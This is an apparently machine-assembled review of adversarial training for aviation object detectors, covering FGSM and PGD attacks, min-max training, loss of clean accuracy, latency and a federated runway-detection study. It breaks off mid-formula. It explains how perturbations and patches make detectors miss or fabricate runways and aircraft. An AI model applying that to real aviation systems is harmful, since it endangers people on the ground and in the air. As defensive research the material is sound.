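# Accuracy and latency costs of adversarially training aviation object detectors

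## What is adversarial training, and which detectors does it concern?

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. Throughout training, an algorithm alters images so that the network gets them wrong, often through changes too slight for a person to notice. The network then learns from these altered images, called adversarial examples, with their correct labels. Researchers first developed the method for classifiers, which name what a picture shows, and later extended it to object detectors, which also mark where each thing is. Aviation has three uses for object detectors: finding the runway on approach; finding aircraft, vehicles and markings on the ground; and finding other aircraft in flight. For all three, the open question is how much the added robustness reduces accuracy and increases training time and reaction time.

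### What a miss or a false alarm means

In *LARD 2.0*, an open dataset of simulated approach images, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) consider the part of a landing from 6,000 m to 280 m before the landing threshold. Their system has three stages. The detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage crops the image to that box and finds the runway's corners, and a third works out the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners. If the detector misses the runway, the later stages have nothing to work on. A false alarm may be worse, since a box around a taxiway or a neighbouring runway can yield a plausible but wrong position. Neighbouring runways are common, as airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

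Fixed cameras monitor traffic on runways, taxiways and aprons. In *Robust Airport Surface Object Detection Based on Graph Neural Network*, Tang and Li treat accurate and robust detection as critical to the safety of that surveillance. A missed vehicle is absent from the traffic picture, and a false detection may hold up an aircraft for no reason. A camera on the aircraft can also be used to follow the taxiway centreline. A network that does this may output a distance from the line instead of a box, and its equivalent of a missed detection is then a steering error.

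In flight, the detector looks for intruders, meaning other aircraft that its own aircraft must avoid. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset of 72,000 simulated images for this task and a simulator that runs whole encounters. When the detector finds an intruder, the system passes the intruder's position to a controller, which selects a manoeuvre such as a climb. If the detector misses the intruder, the controller does not respond to it. The simulator records a near mid-air collision when the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. False alarms raise the alert frequency, which is the share of time steps in which the system advises a manoeuvre.

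### From an image to a set of boxes

Many detectors in this field belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which processes the whole image in one pass. In *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), the network lays three grids over the image, from coarse to fine, and predicts three candidate boxes in every cell. Later versions modify this layout. *Real-Time Flying Object Detection with YOLOv8* (2023) lists grid sizes of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52, which produce 10,647 candidates per image.

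Each candidate is a list of numbers. Four of them specify how to shift and stretch a preset box to fit the object. Another, the objectness score, estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The rest are class scores, one for each kind of object the detector is trained to recognize. A detector with 80 classes therefore outputs 85 numbers per candidate, and one that detects only runways outputs six.

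Two filters then reduce thousands of candidates to a handful. The first, a confidence threshold, discards every box whose score, usually objectness multiplied by class score, falls below a set value. An attacker can therefore hide an object by lowering its score, without moving its box. In sample images from *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection in aerial video, the other defended detectors scored the cars below the usual threshold of 0.50 and so reported none, while the study's own detector found them with an average confidence of 0.62.

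The other filter is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next highest remaining box. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this step. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 can do without it.

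During training, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answer. *What is YOLOv5* (2024) gives it as a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{loc}}$$

The three terms penalise a wrong class, a wrong objectness score and a badly placed box, and the weights λ set their relative importance. For a box that contains an object, the usual objectness penalty is the negative logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a score of 0.3 gives about 1.20. In YOLOv3, a candidate that matches no real object adds nothing to the class and location terms, so in a picture with one runway, almost all the candidates affect the loss only through objectness.

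### How researchers score a detector

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a runway fills a box of 100 by 40 pixels and the detector places its box five pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 3,800 pixels, the total area is 4,200, and the IoU is 0.90. The same five-pixel error on a distant aircraft of 10 by 4 pixels gives 20 divided by 60, or 0.33. A test that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 would accept the runway and reject the aircraft.

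Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. Suppose a test set has four intruders and a detector returns five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector finds three of the intruders and misses the fourth. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75.

Average precision combines precision and recall. It averages the precision at each point in the ranking where the detector finds another real object (here 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75), counting zero for the object it never finds, which gives 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this score over all classes. mAP.5 accepts a box at 50% overlap, while mAP.5:.95 averages over that requirement and stricter ones. On the same everyday photographs, YOLOv3 scored 57.9 on mAP.5 and 33.0 on mAP.5:.95.

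mAP is limited as a safety measure because, as Redmon and Farhadi complain, it depends only on the rank order of the boxes within each class. If a new training method halved every confidence score, mAP would not change, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.50 would report almost nothing. Smyers and colleagues also count collisions and alerts, because the model with the best detection scores does not always perform best in the task that the detector serves.

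### FGSM and PGD

An attacker changes an image's pixels to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the detector's weights. To keep the change small, the attacker alters each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8 grey levels out of 255, a pixel of value 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

The quickest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

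$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y the correct label and θ the network's weights. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this works because networks behave in a largely linear way. If a linear unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, the perturbation can shift its output by εmn. Each change is tiny, but the changes add up over the more than three million inputs in a 1024 by 1024 colour image.

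FGSM takes a single step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its purpose is speed, with no claim to find the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches more carefully. It takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

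Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD-10 is the attack with ten steps. Its images differ from the originals by no more than FGSM images do, but using ten gradients instead of one usually produces a more damaging combination of changes.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the training into a single formula:

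$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer part changes the weights to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. If the loss were small for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack would succeed.

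In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD, and the protection depends on how good that approximation is. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered closely, without outliers, which is a fair reason to trust PGD on the small digit and object images they used. It is weaker evidence for a detector with thousands of candidate boxes and a much larger image.

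A detector has several losses, and an attacker can target any of them. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) found that the gradients of the class loss and the location loss partly conflict in how they would change a pixel. Their method therefore builds one attack from each loss and trains on the more harmful of the two. The following example shows a training step on one runway image with a budget of 8, using invented loss values.

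1. The algorithm adds random noise to the image, at most 8 grey levels per pixel.
2. It computes the gradient of the class loss for every pixel, moves each pixel 8 levels in the harmful direction, and pulls the result back to within 8 levels of the original and within the range 0 to 255.
3. It does the same from the same starting point with the location loss, which gives a second altered image.
4. It computes the full loss on both. Say that the original image has a loss of 0.4, the class attack reaches 2.1 and the location attack 2.6. The algorithm keeps the location attack.
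5. It adjusts the network's weights to lower that 2.6, with the true runway box as the correct answer.

The detector's weights change during training, so a perturbation computed for an image may no longer fool the detector the next time that image is used. The algorithm must then compute a new one, and repeating this search is why adversarial training takes so much computation.

The detectors that Zhang and Wang describe treat "background" as a class, so their class loss already penalises a network for missing the runway. In a YOLO detector with a separate objectness output, much of that penalty comes from the objectness loss, especially when "runway" is the only class. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) found that, on a set of driving scenes, attacks on objectness were 45% more effective than attacks on class or location. A training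 recipe that leaves objectness out of step 2 may therefore miss the most effective attack.

Adversarial training recipes also differ in how much they use unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and the altered image equal weight in the loss. On handwritten digits, their training cut the error rate under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have failed to filter out many of them.

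### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure is meaningful only if the reader knows which attack was used. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered image using a different network, then tries it on the target. Mądry and colleagues report that one of their networks was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% accurate against transfer attacks.

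In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack around the particular defence. The attack in the *ARMOR* images is adaptive, and it is also a patch attack. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that an attacker can print and place in the scene. A pixel budget does not describe a patch, because the patch may change the pixels in its own area by any amount and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

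Attacks also differ in their result. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) distinguish several types, including attacks that make objects vanish, fabricate objects, change an object's class, or slow the detector by flooding NMS with false boxes. Vanishing is the obvious danger for an intruder detector, but fabrication deserves at least as much attention for a runway detector.

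### Three meanings of "latency"

Claims that robustness "costs time" can refer to quite different things, and it helps to give each its own name.

Smyers and colleagues took 73 hours to train their ordinary baseline detector on one graphics card, and adversarial training would take longer. Training happens before the detector enters service, so the extra time delays developers but does not affect aircraft in flight.

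Inference latency is the time the system takes to turn an input image into its final bounding boxes. Jocher and colleagues report latencies of 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds for the YOLO26 family on a data-centre graphics card, but onboard aircraft computers may well be slower. Two aircraft closing at 200 metres per second get about 2.4 metres closer in 11.8 milliseconds.

Detection range is the distance at which the system first reliably detects an approaching aircraft. If training lowers the scores of small, faint targets so that first detection comes at 1,500 metres instead of 2,000, the aircraft loses 2.5 seconds of warning at a closing speed of 200 metres per second, even though each frame takes no longer to process. The pilot or controller experiences this loss of accuracy as a delay, which in this example is about 200 times the delay added by doubling the slowest YOLO26 inference time.

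### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence from aviation cameras is the most relevant, but also the hardest to find. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) trained a runway system on pairs of clean and altered images from the first LARD dataset. They measured its average error on six position and attitude values, so their results are not comparable with mAP figures. Tang and Li cover the airport surface. No published detector for intruders in flight appears to have been trained adversarially.

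A second group of results comes from overhead images, taken from satellites, drones or high cameras. *ARMOR* is in this group and uses 780 training images and 63 test images of one side street. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) is also in this group, but it tests its method on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, as well. The evidence on general-purpose detectors comes from collections like PASCAL VOC and from driving scenes, and it includes most of the careful experiments.

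The formulas and training steps are the same in all these settings, but the measured accuracy losses may differ. Everyday photographs show large objects of many classes, whereas a runway detector may have a single class and an intruder may cover only a few pixels. Cars seen from a fixed height stay roughly the same size, while an approaching aircraft grows from a speck. The same perturbation budget can also have different effects. A change of eight grey levels barely affects the outline of a nearby car, but a distant aircraft in haze may differ from the sky behind it by less than that, so a permitted perturbation could erase it. The detector would then be trained to predict a box around what looks like empty sky.

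## Why does accuracy on clean images fall?

Zhang and Wang made an early measurement of the loss and found one of the largest. They trained SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), a one-pass detector comparable to YOLO, on PASCAL VOC and limited perturbations to 8 grey levels per pixel. With ordinary training, it scored 72.1 mAP.5 on clean images and 1.5 when they attacked its class loss. Adversarial training raised the attacked score to 29.1 but lowered the clean score to 48.0, a loss of one third.

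Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Zhang and Wang's detector on clean images by 24.1 points, from 72.1 to 48.0. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) reports a loss of nearly 30 points because it compares that 48.0 with the 77.5 scored by its own standard SSD.

Even a 24-point drop is large compared with the loss in classifiers, which usually give up only a little clean accuracy, according to Dong and colleagues. The comparison is loose because mAP and classification accuracy count errors differently, but there are reasons to expect detectors to lose more. A classifier has to get one label right for the whole image, while a detector needs a high enough score, the right class and a well-placed box for every object, and computes all of these from shared layers. Zhang and Wang found that attacking only the class loss also made the boxes less accurate,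 and that attacking only the location loss also caused class errors. Training that improves one output can likewise harm the others, because it changes the layers they share.

### Class and location gradients that disagree

An attack on a detector can follow the gradient of the class loss, the location loss, or their sum. When the class and location gradients conflict at many pixels, following the sum makes the attack weaker on either task than it could be. Suppose that at one pixel the class gradient is +3 and the location gradient is −2. The sum is +1, so the attack brightens the pixel, which increases the class error but reduces the location error.

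Zhang and Wang trained one SSD on each kind of attack and compared the results on PASCAL VOC, again with a budget of 8:

| Attack used in training | Clean mAP.5 | Under class attack | Under location attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Class loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Location loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Stronger of class and location | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

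Training on the total loss gave the lowest clean score. Keeping the stronger of two separate attacks instead recovered 9.3 points of clean mAP and improved both attacked scores. But disagreement between gradients cannot be the main cause of the drop in clean accuracy, because the detector trained only on location attacks had no second gradient and still lost 20.2 points.

YOLO detectors add a third loss, for objectness. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* mapped attacks on a driving image from the KITTI dataset and found that class and location attacks occupied separate regions, while objectness attacks overlapped both. It therefore extended Zhang and Wang's rule to three losses. For each image, the algorithm builds one attack from each loss with a perturbation budget of 4, keeps the one that raises the total loss most, and trains YOLOv4 on the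 clean and altered images together.

Under a ten-step attack on objectness, an ordinary YOLOv4 scored 28.4 mAP.5 on KITTI. Training with Zhang and Wang's two-loss rule raised this to 36.1, the three-loss rule to 42.3, and training on objectness attacks alone to 49.4. On a set of traffic scenes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the three trained versions all scored between 33 and 35. The study gives clean scores only for the ordinary detector (80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on the traffic scenes), so the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy is unknown. Even the best KITTI result under attack is about 31 points below the ordinary detector's clean score.

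### Clean and altered images compete for the same weights

Dong and colleagues tested whether learning from clean images conflicts with learning from adversarial ones. They took a detector already trained with Zhang and Wang's adversarial method, trained it for a few more steps on one batch of images, and measured how the loss changed on another batch. After steps on clean images, the loss on other clean images usually fell, but the loss on most adversarial images rose. Steps on adversarial images raised the loss on clean images by more than steps on clean images raised the loss on adversarial ones.

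They also compared the gradients that the two kinds of image produce in each layer:

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}} \rVert^{2}}$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. For a very small training step on adversarial images, R is the change in the clean loss divided by the change in the adversarial loss. A step that lowers the adversarial loss by 0.10 lowers the clean loss by 0.05 if R is 0.5, and raises it by 0.05 if R is −0.5.

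Dong and colleagues found that R was generally high but sometimes negative in the first few layers. They treat the high values as interference too, because they expect a good detector to use separate weights for the peculiarities of each kind of image, which would leave R near zero. By the arithmetic above, however, a positive R means that training on one kind of image helps with the other. The measured rise in loss and the negative values in the early layers are better evidence of a conflict.

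Their remedy, RobustDet, gives the two kinds of image partly different weights:

1. A small additional network, the discriminator, examines the image and outputs a set of proportions that add up to 1, for example 0.9 and 0.1.
2. Each modified layer holds several sets of filters and blends them in those proportions. With two sets, the layer would use 90% of one and 10% of the other.
3. The detector processes the image with the blended filters. A clean image and an altered one should receive different blends.
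4. During training, an extra loss pulls the discriminator's outputs together for images of the same kind and pushes them apart for images of different kinds.
5. In one version, the detector must also reconstruct the clean image from its intermediate features, which discourages it from carrying the perturbation forward.

On PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8, RobustDet scored 75.4 on clean images, 2.1 points below the ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under an attack on the class loss. With reconstruction, it scored 74.8 on clean images and 45.9 under the attack. RobustDet recovered less of the clean accuracy on COCO, which has 80 classes compared with PASCAL VOC's 20. The clean score there fell from 42.0 to 36.7, and to 36.0 with reconstruction.

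It is uncertain how much of the recovery comes from the separate filters. Zhang and Wang trained from random weights, whereas Dong and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images and report no plain adversarial training from the same starting point. When they removed the loss that trains the discriminator to tell the two kinds of image apart, the clean score fell only from 75.4 to 74.9, while the score under the class attack fell from 41.5 to 37.3, so that loss seems to matter more for robustness than for clean accuracy. The discriminator and the extra filters stay in the detector after training, so they may slow it down.

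Dong and colleagues also compared confidence scores, counting only boxes that scored above 0.3. On clean images, confidence was typically about 0.7 for the detector trained by Zhang and Wang's method and about 0.95 for RobustDet. A clean mAP score would not reveal such a fall in confidence, which could make a system with a fixed threshold miss objects.

### One set of statistics for two kinds of image

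Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values passed between layers in a steady range. During training, each of these layers subtracts the current batch's mean from the values and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of both statistics, which the finished detector uses on every new image. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier argument about classifiers, that clean and adversarial images have different statistics and should be normalised separately.

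Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An even mixture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so batch normalisation turns a typical clean value of 0 into −0.7. If the statistics come only from altered images, the same value becomes −2. Zhang and Wang's SSD kept its batch normalisation layers and learned only from altered images, so it may have lost some of its clean accuracy in this way. Shared statistics are probably not the only cause, since Dong and colleagues built RobustDet without batch normalisation and so had no statistics to separate.

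The method of Chen and colleagues, Det-AdvProp, keeps a second set of statistics during training:

1. The algorithm takes a batch of clean images and builds a class attack and a location attack for each one, using the statistics reserved for adversarial images.
2. For each image, it keeps the attack that raises the total loss more.
3. It computes the loss on the clean images with the clean statistics, and the loss on the altered images with the adversarial statistics.
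4. It adds the two losses and adjusts the weights, which both kinds of image still share.
5. After training, it discards the adversarial statistics. The finished detector has the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

Chen and colleagues tested this on COCO with EfficientDet detectors ranging in size from D0, the smallest, to D5. With a budget of 1 grey level, adversarial training by Zhang and Wang's method lowered the mAP.5:.95 of D1 from 40.2 to 38.0 and of D3 from 46.8 to 45.3. Det-AdvProp scored 40.5 and 47.6, slightly better than ordinary training. The extra computation does not explain the gain, because three times as much ordinary training reached only 40.3 and 47.0.

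Small networks benefited less. When the attacks maximised the loss, D0 fell from 34.3 to 34.0 while D5 rose from 51.3 to 51.8. With milder attacks that pushed the detector towards random wrong labels, D0 reached 34.7, but only 34.2 with an attack budget of 2. The difference matters for an aircraft whose onboard computer can run only a small detector.

Chen and colleagues also trained D3 on single classes, a setting closer to runway detection. The score rose from 58.2 to 58.5 for people, which had 66,808 training images, and from 25.4 to 28.7 for doughnuts, which had 1,585. Adversarial images may therefore be more useful as extra training data when ordinary images are scarce.

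These results leave open whether a detector can become robust to attack without losing clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured robustness on natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, and on images from another dataset, but they report no scores under attack. In the finished detector, an attacked image would pass through layers that use the clean statistics, a combination that never occurred in training. When Chen and colleagues used separate sets of statistics for class attacks and location attacks, the clean score of D3 fell to 46.7. They suspect that training on two sets of altered images left the detector underfitted to the clean ones.

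### How much weight to give the altered images

Many training recipes combine the two kinds of image in a mixed loss:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

At α = 0 this is ordinary training, and at α = 1 the detector learns only from altered images, as Zhang and Wang's did. Goodfellow and colleagues used equal weighting, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

An invented example shows how raising α can increase clean loss. Suppose training can arrive at either of two sets of weights. Set A has a clean loss of 0.4 and an adversarial loss of 2.6, and set B has losses of 0.9 and 1.2. At α = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.62 for A and 0.93 for B, so minimizing it favors A. At α = 0.5, it is 1.50 for A and 1.05 for B, so minimizing it favors B, even though B's clean loss is more than double A's. The switch comes at an α of about 0.26, well below one half, because B's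 adversarial loss is 1.4 lower than A's while its clean loss is only 0.5 higher.

In *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Huang and Pan (2020) varied both α and the budget while training with one-step attacks. Setting α = 0.5 gave better clean accuracy than training on altered images alone. They kept that setting for their main experiments and chose a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels.

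When detectors were trained on altered images alone, smaller budgets improved both the clean and the attacked scores. Xu and colleagues suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks learns to resist those attacks but loses resistance to attacks with more steps. They think this also explains Zhang and Wang's large drop in accuracy on clean images. That explanation does not fit Zhang and Wang's tests well, because the accuracy of their adversarially trained detectors stayed fairly steady as the number of attack steps increased.

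Changing the loss function can shift the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness without removing it. *FrameShield* (2025), a study of detecting unusual events in video, replaced its standard adversarial loss with TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's outputs for a clean image and its altered version differ. Clean accuracy improved slightly, but robustness under PGD attacks fell noticeably on every dataset. *FrameShield* describes the trade-off as intrinsic to robust optimisation. Its task is different from object detection, so its results support the general pattern but provide little evidence of how much clean accuracy a detector would lose.

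Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by making the features of an altered image resemble those of a clean one. Their method, feature alignment, has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary detector on clean images. Keep one copy unchanged as the teacher, and use it as the starting point for the student, the detector that will go through adversarial training.
2. Build an altered version of each training image.
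3. Run the altered image through the student's base network and average each feature over the whole picture, which leaves one number per feature.
4. Run the clean image through both the teacher and the student, and average their features in the same way.
5. Add two penalties to the mixed loss. One grows as the student's features for the altered image move away from the teacher's features for the clean image, and the other as they move away from the student's own features for the clean image.

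On COCO, an ordinary YOLOv3 scored 54.5 mAP.5 on clean images and an average of 6.5 under attacks of one to ten steps. Plain adversarial training lowered the clean score by 5.5 points to 49.0 and raised the attacked score by 2.4 points to 8.9. Feature alignment raised both scores, to 51.0 and 12.0, recovering 2.0 of the 5.5 clean points lost. Averaging over the whole picture may work best for large objects, since an object of a few pixels contributes little to the average.

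### Adding altered images or replacing clean ones

A developer can set the balance between clean and altered images through the training data as well as through α. They can add altered images to the clean set, or replace clean images with altered ones so that the set stays the same size. Canady, Zhou and colleagues tried both methods on PASCAL VOC in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*.

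They divided the 16,551 training images into four groups and attacked one to make objects vanish, one to fabricate objects, one to change classes, and one to cause errors of any kind. They added the images from successful attacks to the training set. These made up 37% to 39% of the enlarged set, which corresponds to an α of roughly 0.4 in the mixed loss. On clean images, ordinary detectors scored 1–3% mAP higher than the adversarially trained ones. Under attack, the adversarially trained YOLOv3 scored up to 17% mAP higher than the ordinary one.

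The training program replaced images at random. Each time it loaded an image, it used either the clean version or one altered by one of the four attacks, with a budget of 8, 16 or 32. If all five options were equally likely, 80% of the images were altered, which corresponds to an α of 0.8. On clean images, YOLOv3 scored slightly lower than its ordinary counterpart, while Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, did as well as its ordinary version or better. The mixed loss would lead one to expect a larger drop in clean accuracy at that α. Tang and Li also report a rise in clean accuracy, on airport-surface images.

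Canady and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfitted when added images enlarged the training set, and that replacing images instead avoided this. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation because several other things also changed. With replacement, the images came from attacks on three networks instead of one, and each detector saw several attack budgets instead of one. The Faster R-CNN models were also pretrained on COCO, while the YOLOv3 models started from scratch.

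Both versions used attacked images computed in advance, whereas the min-max form of adversarial training adapts the attacks as the detector changes. Using fixed attacks makes training easier and may preserve accuracy on clean images, but it probably also leaves the detector weaker against new attacks.

### Why some detectors lose 2 points and others 30

Other researchers have used Zhang and Wang's rule of keeping the stronger of two attacks as a baseline, so there are results for much the same method at three budgets:

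| Study | Detector and dataset | Training budget (grey levels) | Clean mAP, ordinary → adversarial | Share of clean mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | SSD, PASCAL VOC | 8 | 72.1 → 48.0 | 33% |
| Zhang and Wang | SSD, COCO | 8 | 39.8 → 27.8 | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv3, COCO | about 2.5 | 54.5 → 48.8 | 10% |
| Chen and colleagues | EfficientDet-D1, COCO | 1 | 40.2 → 38.0 | 5% |
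| Chen and colleagues | EfficientDet-D3, COCO | 1 | 46.8 → 45.3 | 3% |

The loss of accuracy on clean images shrinks steadily as the perturbation budget shrinks. A plausible reason is that, to withstand a change of 8 grey levels, a detector has to stop relying on any detail that such a change can overwrite, including some that are useful on clean images. A change of 1 level can overwrite far fewer of these details.

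The budget probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the rest of the training also became gentler. Zhang and Wang trained from random weights on altered images only. Xu and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images and gave those images half the weight in the loss. Chen and colleagues normally started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Chen and colleagues report mAP.5:.95, while the others report mAP.5, so the last column is a safer comparison than the points, though still imperfect.

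The choice of dataset matters less than the point losses imply. Zhang and Wang's SSD lost 24.1 points on PASCAL VOC and 12.0 on COCO, but both losses were nearly the same share of its original score, which was much lower on COCO. The dataset had a clearer effect on RobustDet, which lost 3% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC and 13% on COCO.

More attack steps in training can also lower clean accuracy. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 scored 72.4, 66.5 and 60.4 on clean images after plain adversarial training with one, two and three steps. Each step could change a pixel by about 2.5 levels, so by their formula the total budget also grew, and the results don't separate the effect of steps from the effect of budget. Feature alignment raised the three-step score to 67.7. Chen and colleagues, using budgets of no more than 3, found that attacks with several steps gave almost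 the same results as attacks with one.

The choice of network may matter as much as any of these settings. Faster R-CNN's clean score fell only 1.2 points, from 83.4 to 82.2, under the same change from one step to three. With two steps, it was about as robust as YOLOv3, averaging 23.6 under attack compared with YOLOv3's 21.7, so weak robustness alone does not explain its high clean score. Xu and colleagues give no score for ordinary training on PASCAL VOC, so the total drop in clean accuracy is unknown for both detectors.

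### Do the old losses still hold?

All these measurements use networks several generations old, and newer ones still need a defence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested attacks on images of people against YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2, a detector built partly from transformer layers. The attack success rates were 78.3%, 65.3% and 61.9% respectively at a confidence threshold of 0.5, and 67.2%, 40.7% and 34.7% at a threshold of 0.1. Attacks that work by pushing a score below the threshold succeed more easily when the threshold is high. If adversarial training also lowers confidence, as it did in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the choice of threshold matters even more.

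Recent statements about the accuracy lost through adversarial training rest largely on older results. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) concludes that all the adversarial training schemes it reviews lowered accuracy, but its examples are Zhang and Wang's method and a class-wise method from 2021. Winter and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compares training strategies, focusing on how robustness holds up under different attacks. The 2026 evaluation of YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 does not include adversarially trained versions, so it doesn't show how the training would affect their accuracy on clean images.

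There is reason to expect some loss in any network that learns clean and adversarial images with the same weights, though the size of the loss could well differ between networks. Transformer layers usually normalise each image separately, without averages shared across a batch, so mixed statistics should be less of a problem in them. RT-DETRv2 still has a convolutional base network with batch normalisation, so separate statistics might help there.

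## What has been measured on runway detectors?

Only one published study appears to have trained a runway detector adversarially. Li and colleagues, at Lancaster University, used separate normalisation for clean and attacked images, and their network was only slightly less accurate under attack than on clean images. In their experiments, adversarial training made the network much more robust to the attacks used in training. They give no clean-image result for the same network trained without attacked images, so the effect of adversarial training on clean-image accuracy remains unknown.

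### Training the Lancaster network

The images came from the first version of LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) generated most of them with Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from a chosen position. The training set contains 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, in clear daylight with the runway fully in view. The simulated aircraft are between about 150 m and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) from the aiming point on the runway.

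Li and colleagues used federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train on their own images and send only the learned values to a central server. The training had seven steps:

1. Pre-train ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 307 million weights, to find lane markings in 35,000 road images. Lanes and runways have similar visual features.
2. Freeze these weights and insert small scale-and-shift layers between the network's operations. Each layer multiplies a feature by a learned number γ and adds another, β. Only these numbers and the output layer change from here on, about 1.5 million values per client.
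3. Give each of five clients 2,800 randomly chosen LARD images.
4. At each client, make an attacked copy of every image, for example with FGSM, and feed the two to the network as a pair. The clean image passes through batch normalisation. The attacked one passes through random normalisation aggregation, which switches at random between several kinds of normalisation.
5. Adjust the scale-and-shift values so that the two images in a pair produce similar features.
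6. Average the five clients' values on the server and send the result back for another round.
7. After the last round, merge the scale-and-shift layers into the frozen weights.

The merging works because scaling and shifting are linear. If a frozen layer computes 3x + 1 and the learned scale and shift are 2 and 0.5, together they compute 2(3x + 1) + 0.5, or 6x + 2.5, which a single layer can compute. These layers therefore add no parameters to the finished network.

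Li and colleagues do not explain which of the two kinds of normalisation a test image receives. If clean images received one and attacked images the other, the tests relied on information that a detector in flight would lack. RobustDet avoids this problem by using a discriminator to judge whether an image has been attacked, and Det-AdvProp avoids it by keeping only the clean statistics.

Their pairing loss also leaves a gap. For N pairs of clean features x and attacked features a, client m minimises

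$$\mathcal{L}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert(\gamma_{\text{cl}}\odot x_n+\beta_{\text{cl}})-(\gamma_{\text{adv}}\odot a_n+\beta_{\text{adv}})\big\rVert_2^2$$

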